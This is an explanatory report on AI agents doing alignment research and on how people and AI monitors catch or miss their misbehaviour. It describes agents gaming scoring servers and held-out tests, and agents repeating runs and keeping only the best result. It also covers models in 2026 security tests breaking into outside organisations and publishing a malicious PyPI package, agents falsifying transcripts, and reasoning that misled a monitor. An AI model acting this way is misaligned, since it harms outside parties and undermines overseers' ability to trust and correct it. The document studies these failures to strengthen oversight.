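The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it learns from correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a PGR of 0.23 means the student is right 64.6 percent of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means it is right 79.4 percent of the time.

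Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing, or $22 per agent-hour. This shows that agents can make fast progress on a research problem when a server can score every attempt. It doesn't show the most that people could have achieved, because the two researchers weren't inventing new methods and, at eight hours a day, would have worked about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total.

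In the main experiment, each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of some training examples. Anthropic also describes a version in which all the agents started from the same place. They quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered nearly three times as much of the gap as the researchers had.

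### What the agents noticed about the tests

The agents found several weaknesses in the tests that the researchers had overlooked. On a set of maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. For a set of coding problems, the researchers had collected solutions from several models so that one model's style wouldn't give the answers away. The agents grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups were more often right. They also ran the code to see whether it worked.

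The agents found these patterns without being told about them, so they could spot something unexpected in their data when it helped their score. The experiment didn't test whether they would also spot anomalies that didn't affect their score.

Some of the gaming would have been hard to see from the scores alone. The agents that extracted correct answers from the scoring server targeted only five test questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, that raises accuracy by at most half a percentage point. With the invented 20-point gap used above, the PGR rises by at most 0.025, and an overseer would see another small gain in a score that was already rising.

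Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries. It doesn't say how it found them or how many there were, so the miss rate is unknown. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. With more practical limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and still gamed the score.

The agents could also train a model many times with different random seeds, keep the one that scored best on the test, and use it to train the next model. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring made their test set more like a practice set. The 0.97 is therefore probably a little too high, even with the disqualified entries excluded.

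Results on new kinds of data are better evidence. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was about twice what the researchers' methods achieved. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the half-point improvement was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account gives its earlier score as 0.78. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the best method would have worked.

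### Ten known failures

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten failures in small open models. These included sycophancy, deception, power seeking, social bias, and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the team scored a method by the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions.

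The geometric mean penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third has an ordinary average of 57 percent but a geometric mean of 40 percent. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its score is zero. The agents' best methods scored from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking.

For comparison, the team recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. These researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, which the team implemented and scored. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average.

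The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities. A researcher who saw a zero caused by one neglected benchmark could presumably have fixed the problem on a second try. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method relied on the same mechanism, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The agents' advantage there seems to have come mostly from being able to test and refine their method.

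The gains carried over to new tests. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. It usually did better in conversations with Petri too, an automated auditing tool in which one model invents situations to provoke another into misbehaving. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The team's check for side effects tested one model at a time, so it missed a pattern that was visible only across the ten runs. The check disqualified a method if the trained model became clearly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions. According to the appendix by Chen and colleagues, scores for following instructions fell in all ten winning models, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Every model passed because each drop was within the margin of error. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, the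 probability of all ten falling would have been 1 in 1,024. The true probability is higher because the ten runs used only five different starting models, but even five independent falls would have a probability of only 1 in 32. People noticed the pattern when they plotted the ten results together.

### Failures that have no benchmark

People build a benchmark for a failure only after noticing the failure and deciding it is worth measuring. Success on the ten benchmarks therefore shows that agents can fix a problem people have described to them, but it is weak evidence that the agents would find a new one.

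The additional tests do little to change this. The unseen benchmarks measured the same ten failures with new questions or in a new format. The auditing model invented its own scenarios, but its instructions named the behaviour it should try to provoke. An audit for sycophancy could uncover something else by accident, but its score would not reflect it.

The experiment may well have produced new failures that nobody looked for. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, most of which fine-tuned a small model on a narrow set of examples, the kind of training that led to the discovery of emergent misalignment. The evaluator tested each model on its target benchmarks and on the three general abilities. A model that had become less sycophantic but hostile on an unrelated subject could have received a good score, and the team would have had no particular reason to talk to it.

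Chen and colleagues know that fixing one failure can make another worse. In a later trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the team rejected any data that significantly worsened one of the ten failures. The best result closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the trial offered no protection against failures outside those ten. The team proposes a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a benchmark, but someone would have to notice those examples first.

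### Good curves and wrong impressions

In August 2026 the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three of its own research runs. In each, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings, or roughly one every five minutes. A program scored each finding and put it on a leaderboard.

Nobody could read all of this carefully, so the team used check-ins. They copied an agent's conversation partway through the run, asked the copy what it was trying to achieve, and had another model rate from 0 to 100 how well the answer matched what the researcher wanted.

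In the first run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up concepts without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. But the team learned from the check-ins that one agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor's, and another had given up on the public test and was working directly on the held-out score. A third had decided that the held-out score was mostly noise, and submitted more than ten nearly identical entries, hoping one would score well by chance.

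An agent can inflate a method's score by repeating an experiment and reporting only the best result. Suppose a method's true score is 60 and the measurement has a standard deviation of 2. The best of ten repeats will be about 63 on average, though the method hasn't improved. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied also did this, and it accounted for 26 of the 39 methods for which their monitor found cheating.

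In the second run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) that would survive further training. The score was too easy and reached its maximum almost at once. The agents then built harder tests and used them to improve the backdoor. The team considered this by far the most successful of the three runs, and a repeat went similarly. The results suggest that agents will do useful work outside their assigned score when they have nothing more to gain from that score. But the agents' descriptions of their work became so full of private shorthand that people struggled to check the work.

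In the third run, the score was a poor match for the task. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading to AI safety researchers, and a language model graded the post. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed, because the agents had discovered that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. When the team intervened and asked for real research, the agents mostly went back to pursuing the score. The team points out that asking them to argue for a fixed conclusion may have encouraged this.

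The team repeated the third run with a different model, and the researcher dismissed the results as worthless. This time the researcher was too pessimistic, because the check-ins showed some real work. For example, one agent restarted with a fresh memory and began to collect data from a research forum, but it went back to trying to raise its score after it lost first place on the leaderboard.

One researcher overlooked cheating in a run that seemed to go well, and another overlooked good work in a run that seemed to go badly. The team suspects that researchers with an impression of a run will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find. That would repeat the mistake of the students who tested three hypotheses but never plotted the data, and so missed the gorilla in it.

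These are only three tasks, and the check-ins are imperfect evidence because an agent can lie when asked about its goals, and the question itself may influence the answer. The records of what the agents submitted are more reliable, and in the examples above they largely agree with the check-ins.

### Surprises that people had to interpret

Long before language models did research, computers produced results that their users didn't expect. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 such cases, many from the researchers involved.

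In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that combined simulated laboratory parts into new experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. He let it use two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three possible shared states. Krenn assumed the combined system could have at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. A week later, the program found an experiment with ten dimensions.

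Krenn and his adviser, Anton Zeilinger, discussed the result for several days before they understood it. The program had arranged the parts so that either crystal could have produced all the photons, and this uncertainty about their origin provided the extra dimension. It had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn didn't know and that nobody had connected with this kind of entanglement. The researchers later counted the ways of combining more photon sources and got the sequence 1, 1, 6, 6240. They looked it up and found that it was already known in graph theory, and this connection led to several further discoveries.

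Nothing in the program predicted a limit of nine dimensions, so it treated ten as a result that met its criteria. Ten was an anomaly only to Krenn, who had wrongly expected a limit of exactly nine. A current research agent knows far more physics than that program and might well have recognised the anomaly. But it would have needed to compare the result with a prediction, and working toward a score doesn't require that comparison.

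In another case, an agent scored well without doing its task. Researchers trained it to play the dungeon game NetHack, where it had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Its recorded success rate was 40 percent, far higher than that of earlier systems. When the researchers watched recordings of its play, they found that it never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made its character hallucinate, so nearby monsters looked like random creatures. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the game's scoring program counted this as success. Without the recordings, the researchers could easily have reported a breakthrough.

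### Misleading assessments without bad intent

These failures all happened in experiments where people could check what the agents had done. Bowkis and colleagues consider what similar errors could do to a company's decision to release a model. They describe an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation of AI is not scheming. They argue that honest agents could produce an assessment that is convincing but badly wrong.

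Individual research results may contain errors that nobody can easily check. For example, an agent might run an honesty test correctly but misjudge how much the test reveals about a model's behaviour in use. No benchmark can settle that question, and people's judgment about it may be systematically wrong. Even if every result is correct within its stated uncertainty, whoever combines them may overlook how correlated the results are.

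Human researchers make both kinds of error too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' errors may be harder to catch. Agents make unfamiliar mistakes, such as the revealing file name, and may produce more work than people can review or rely on arguments that people can't follow. Training for human approval also tends to leave the errors that reviewers don't notice.

To illustrate that last effect with invented numbers, suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, and reviewers would catch half of them. Training removes 90 percent of the errors that reviewers would catch and 10 percent of the others, which leaves 5 that they would catch and 45 that they would miss. The research is better because it has half as many errors. But the reviewers' miss rate has risen from 50 to 90 percent, and they will find so few errors that they may trust the work too much.

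Errors can also spread through a shared measure. If agents begin to design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one will affect every later project that tries to score better on it, so a hundred successful projects would provide little more reassurance than one.

The paper presents an argument and doesn't measure how often such assessments would go wrong. If agents make unfamiliar mistakes, as it claims, people and agents may tend to miss different things, and a team that includes both could then catch more than either would alone.

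### Five readers with the same blind spot

The benefit of extra readers depends heavily on whether they miss the same things. Suppose five AI readers examine every record, and each misses 30 percent of the anomalies. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss an anomaly is

0.3⁵ = 0.00243,

or about 0.24 percent. Out of 1,000 anomalies, they would jointly miss two or three.

Now suppose that one fifth of the anomalies are invisible to all five, perhaps because the readers are copies of one model. Each reader still misses 30 percent overall, so it must miss 12.5 percent of the visible ones, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The chance that all five miss an anomaly is then

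0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁵ ≈ 0.20002,

or about 20 percent. Out of 1,000 anomalies, one reader would miss 300 and all five together would still miss 200. The joint miss rate is more than 80 times as high as with independent readers, although no single reader has become any worse.

Even a small shared blind spot almost completely determines the result:

| Invisible to all five | Each reader's miss rate on the rest | Missed by all five |
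|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.24% |
| 5% | 26% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 22% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 20.0% |

Adding more copies of the same reader would not reduce the 20 percent of anomalies that it can't see. Adding a different reader who could see half of those would reduce the share to about 10 percent, even if the new reader were mediocre in other ways.

Nobody has measured the blind spot that automated alignment researchers share, but there are signs that copies of a model think alike. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic kind of training, as did 95 percent of those for power seeking. In Arcadia Impact's third task, the agents in both runs thought of the same unusual piece of evidence, the share of a software project's changes that Claude had written. These examples concern agents' ideas, and agents with similar ideas might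 still notice different anomalies. But it would be risky to assume that they miss anomalies independently.

### The case for letting agents do the noticing

Agents can also read for much less money than people. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers. The $4 excludes the computing needed to train models, which an agent that only reads doesn't need. A person would need 650 hours to read the 13-million-token evaluation mentioned earlier, which would cost $97,500. A model could read it once for $65, at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens.

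The same team had a monitor read the records of all 1,601 of its attempts, including the agents' reasoning. The monitor rated each part of a record for signs of cheating, and a stronger model then reviewed the suspicious records in full. People would probably not have done this by hand. Getting bored after half an hour is also a serious weakness of human overseers that agents don't have.

Models can also sometimes point out an oddity without being asked. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which Claude 3 Opus had to find a sentence about pizza toppings in a large collection of documents on programming, startups and careers. Claude found the sentence and added that someone might have inserted it as a joke or a test, because it seemed so out of place. Wen and colleagues note that an agent can read the training logs of a failed experiment, find out what went wrong and rescue a good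 idea that a search program using only the score would drop.

An obvious improvement is to tell agents to report anything odd. None of the three teams tested this, so their results don't show that agents would do it badly. Chen and colleagues came closest with a monitor whose list of kinds of cheating ended with an "other" category, but that category covered only ways of raising the score. Agents trying to climb a leaderboard may neglect an instruction to report oddities, just as Arcadia Impact's agents neglected the team's request for better research. A separate agent with no score to raise might follow the instruction more reliably.

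People would still have to decide which reports matter. If an agent listed five oddities in each of 1,601 records, a person would have 8,005 reports to check, which would take more than 1,300 hours at ten minutes each. Another agent could sort the reports first, but if it were a copy of the first, it might dismiss the same anomalies that the first had failed to take seriously.

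## Searching millions of transcripts for incidents nobody noticed

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Neither company had noticed at the time. Both had kept records of what the models did, and later used AI to read far more of them than people could. The incidents are therefore good evidence of how well AI readers find something that everyone has overlooked.

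### The early signs at OpenAI

The tests measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on closed environments to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team first noticed a problem in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, when it saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a security test whose agents were using an internal software service to leave each other messages, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, another alert led responders to evidence that someone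 or something had taken control of it. They took the service offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the response still didn't realise that the message board mattered.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

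On 19 July a third alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. Investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys in files the agents had saved, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion. OpenAI announced its involvement a day later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI had learned of the breach only about a week after it happened.

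OpenAI's staff completed most of the five steps of noticing. They had a record, looked at it, saw that it was odd, and on 27 June found the right cause instead of blaming a fault. But they misjudged how much the problem mattered. On 5 July they fixed it as a security flaw, which it was, without acting on what it showed about the agents.

As with ROME, the alerts came from ordinary security software. OpenAI used monitors that read models' chains of thought on many training runs, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI had by then improved at least some of its monitoring with hindsight. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the test continued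 after the 27 June alert, two weeks before the breach.

### Four incidents and an incomplete search

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

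All the tests came from Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests. Each model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's system. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model got into an unrelated organisation's system after its assigned target had shut down. PyPI's automatic security checks detected the malicious package and removed it within an hour, but evidently nobody traced it back to a test at Anthropic.

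Anthropic relied on AI agents for this search because it had so many transcripts and wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In a longer assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic reports that the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. One transcript contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system. The incident went unnoticed for about seven months and was found partly by accident.

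In the January run, the model made its target unreachable by mistake, realised that the task was now impossible and tried to abandon it. An error in Anthropic's software prevented it from stopping, and it tried to give up seven more times. A program that counted failed attempts to quit could have drawn someone's attention to the run, but that person might still have fixed the software error and looked no further.

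Most of these incidents probably went unnoticed because nobody read the transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally used automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The four incidents involved seven runs in total. If a company reviews a random 1 percent of its transcripts, the chance that the sample includes at least one of seven particular runs is

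1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.07.

With a 10 percent sample, the chance is about 0.52. The reader would then still have to recognise the problem.

### Seven runs among 9.2 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first filter selected the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

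People couldn't have done this. At ten minutes per transcript, reading 9.2 million would take one person about 770 years of full-time work. But the seven known runs are only about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts that Claude reviewed. If Claude had a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it would wrongly flag

9,200,000 × 0.001 = 9,200

transcripts. Even if it also flagged all seven real ones, only about one flag in 1,300 would be real. A person would need more than 1,500 hours to check them at ten minutes each, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that they would be prone to miss the real ones. For half of the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be below one in a million.

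A second AI reader could reduce the number of false alarms. If it also had a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, and its errors were independent of the first reader's, about nine would remain. However, two copies of one model would probably be misled by many of the same transcripts. A second reader would also dismiss some real incidents that the first had flagged. If each reader independently misses 10 percent of real incidents, the two in sequence miss 19 percent. Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts Claude flagged or how many a person then read, so outsiders can't work out the real rates.

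The search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that its miss rate isn't very high. But even a search that missed half of all incidents would find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it set up the wider search, which presumably made them easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

The first stage also discarded more than 470 million transcripts because they showed no sign of internet access, so Claude could not have noticed any strange behavior in them. The result is fairly reassuring about other break-ins of this kind, but it is little evidence about anything else the transcripts might contain.

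### Evidence that the models discounted

Anthropic studied the first three incidents in depth and found that the models had misread their situation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if it was on the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise.

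Anthropic classified how Mythos 5's reasoning treated the outputs it received from the systems it was using. In 72 percent of cases the model described the output as part of the simulation, and in 27 percent it didn't consider whether the output was real or simulated. It clearly recognised a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1 percent. The company then showed each output on its own to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79 percent of the outputs came from real systems.

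The comparison isn't quite fair to the original model, because the fresh copies had to answer a direct question, while the original was doing another task and any mention it made of the matter was unprompted. But excluding the cases in which the original expressed no view raises its figure only to between 1 and 2 percent.

A better defence of Mythos 5 is that the context contained real evidence. Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access, and security tests often include realistic details, so some doubt about the first few signs was reasonable. Suppose the instructions justified odds of 99 to 1 that everything was simulated, and that each output was three times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After five independent outputs, the odds that the systems were real would be

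3⁵ / 99 ≈ 2.5 to 1.

Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. Its outputs weren't independent evidence, because an elaborate simulation could imitate many details at once. Even so, the instructions can't easily justify holding a belief despite so much contrary evidence, especially as the model never tested it systematically.

The research model did run tests. It spent about 50,000 tokens on whether the internet was real and decided that it was inside a complete replica. In that time it took 31 percent of the evidence as a sign of a real system, while a fresh copy took 66 percent that way. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5, because the original model and the copy were considering the same question. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time, so the original mistake wasn't a fluke.

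In the plot-reading experiments, too, a copy that saw a plot without its context described it more accurately than one that knew what to expect. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the context included the model's own earlier decisions. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of its answers. When it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, the figure was near zero, although the evidence had grown.

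Mythos 5 often carried on with its plan even when it recognised signs that the systems might be real. Anthropic edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, making the systems look more clearly real, and replayed it. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45 percent of the time, much as before. It reliably gave up its original route only when Anthropic added a line saying explicitly that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 percent of replays.

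Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It noticed that the company it was attacking was real, but assumed the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. When Anthropic replayed key moments of the run, the model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5 percent of the replays. With a notice on the company's system forbidding access, the model accessed the system in about 23 percent of replays, down from about 69 percent, and most of that access was read-only.

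### A monitor that believed the model

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can pick up the model's mistakes. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the three transcripts to see whether it would have caught the incidents. The monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts after a run, and a second stage filters the flags.

The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, and Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. The model kept writing that everything was simulated, so the monitor classified its actions as permissible. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, the model's actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions.

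The chain of thought misled the monitor about one incident, but removing the reasoning from every transcript wouldn't solve the problem. The monitor caught another incident, the research model's, only because that model eventually realised it had done harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. Nothing in the model's actions or their results had raised a flag.

If the 1 percent rate holds for the whole Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 19 actions. A company could decide to investigate any transcript with even one flagged action, and would then have caught this one. But long transcripts offer many chances for a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of ordinary actions, independently, an innocent transcript of 1,900 actions has a probability of

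1 − 0.999¹⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.85

of containing at least one flag. A company that investigated every such transcript would mostly be investigating innocent ones.

### How Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic at first judged the incidents much as the monitor had. On 30 July the company wrote that they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It argued that the models had been told they had no internet access and had therefore believed, arguably reasonably, that the real systems were simulated. By September it had concluded that the incidents also showed biased reasoning and recklessness. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

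These incidents wouldn't have happened without the operational failure, but finding a true and familiar cause made it easy to stop looking for another. Blaming the operational failure was also more comfortable for a company that sells the models, so Anthropic deserves credit for continuing to investigate and publishing the Mythos 5 transcript.

Anthropic also had to revise a more hopeful observation from July, that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real. The company later restarted the model from that point many times and let it take up to ten more actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5 percent of these replays, so its original decision may have been lucky, and relying on a single transcript had made it look more careful than it was.

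Anthropic's later conclusions also have limits, because the company was investigating its own models and relied heavily on AI graders whose judgements it couldn't check in full by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as transcripts with and without added evidence, than in any single percentage.

### Monitors that would have worked

Several other systems would have caught at least some of the incidents. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The security filters on its public models would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and so would the filter for its coding product's automatic mode in two of them. The shares of each model's activity that they flagged or blocked were:

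| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing monitor, reading afterwards | about 1% | about 50% | caught once the model described the harm |
| Automatic-mode filter | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Security filters | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |

These results are only partly reassuring. Anthropic built the live monitors in response to these incidents, so catching them is an easy test. The security filters caught every incident, but they react to almost any attempt to break into a system, and when they were given the full transcripts, the instructions alone triggered them. They would also stop nearly every legitimate security test, so Anthropic doesn't use them during those tests.

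No single monitor in the table did well for a reason that would clearly apply to a new kind of misbehaviour. But the existing monitor and the automatic-mode filter failed on different transcripts, so using both would have caught all three incidents. This is some evidence that monitors with different instructions tend to miss different things, even when the same company builds them.

### Newer models in simulated replays

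Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran other models in it. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outside system, in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 percent and 33 percent of runs, respectively.

The improvement is less clear when the comparison includes older models. Opus 4.6 did something severely harmful in 21 percent of runs and Opus 4.7 in 22 percent, so on this test the newest models look better mainly because Mythos 5 was unusually bad. A second test gives better evidence of progress, measuring how often models tried to get out of a closed environment when they couldn't otherwise finish a task. Opus 4.7 tried in 48 percent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 percent, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

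Anthropic believes part of the difference comes from training on impossible tasks, where the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. It left early versions of this training out of the final Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake.

Another possibility is that newer models are better at recognising tests. The replays really were simulated, so a model that identified them as simulated was correct, and it might behave differently on the real internet. The same question came up after a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model did things outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*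 (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

### What outside investigators could check

In September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the four incidents independently for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from other periods. METR appears not to have published its findings by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a lighter check for METR, based only on Anthropic's internal report from August. That report describes the monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning misled, but a reviewer with only a description can't run the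 monitor on a transcript and see it fail.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers OpenAI's incident, which METR investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

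They found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, always on a small scale. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check their records for cheating. An agent may therefore have a reason to alter its records, and a monitor could then read a whole transcript without seeing what the agent did. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its own four incidents.

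### AI monitors after the incidents

Both companies now depend on AI to monitor their agents much more than they did in July. OpenAI requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests, and whenever its more capable Astra models use tools for any purpose. Anthropic has added a program that blocks suspected escapes from a test in real time, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also extended its monitoring of stored transcripts to nearly all its internal work with agents.

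Anthropic is also experimenting with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, which might reveal what its written reasoning leaves out. It applied one of these tools to 234 actions for which Mythos 5 had described its environment as simulated. In 44 of them (19 percent), the translation suggested that the environment was real, although nothing in the model's own text did. The tool can make things up, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would give the same reading in environments that really were simulated. Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

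People still decide what to do about most serious alerts. At OpenAI, alerts now go directly to researchers and security engineers, who are expected to respond to the most severe ones by pausing the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, before this rule existed, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

The rule will be hard to follow if there are too many false alarms. If each alert takes 30 minutes to check, one person can check 16 in an eight-hour shift. A monitor that reads 100,000 runs a day and wrongly raises a severe alert for 0.1 percent of them would produce 100 false alarms a day, enough to occupy more than six people full time.

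Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag reinforcement learning tasks that are broken or easy to cheat on. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

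## Ways to notice more, and how to measure what is missed

Stricter rules for dismissing flags help only after a monitor has raised a flag. Other remedies target the earlier steps, but most of the evidence for them comes from outside AI safety, and few teams have tried them on real alignment research.

### Predictions written down in advance

If investigators write down what they expect before a run, they can more easily recognise an unexpected result. The result is also harder to explain away, because other people can compare it with the prediction. Preregistration is a public form of this practice, in which researchers record their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data.

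*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, for which a journal decides whether to publish a study before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of 152 ordinary papers, but in only 44 percent of 71 Registered Reports. Failed predictions are apparently common, and nearly all of them are missing from the ordinary literature. Writing down the prediction in advance may explain only part of the gap. A journal's promise to publish also removes a reason to leave a disappointing result unpublished, and researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas.

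Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, report a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 large trials of heart treatments published before 2000, and more null results among the 25 later ones. Public registration of trials spread in the same period, but standard care also improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit.

Preregistration may also save effort on false leads. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) examined parapsychology, the study of supposed abilities such as telepathy, and found significant results in 16 percent of preregistered studies and 46.6 percent of those that were not preregistered. Most scientists doubt that such abilities exist, so many of the extra positive results were probably false alarms.

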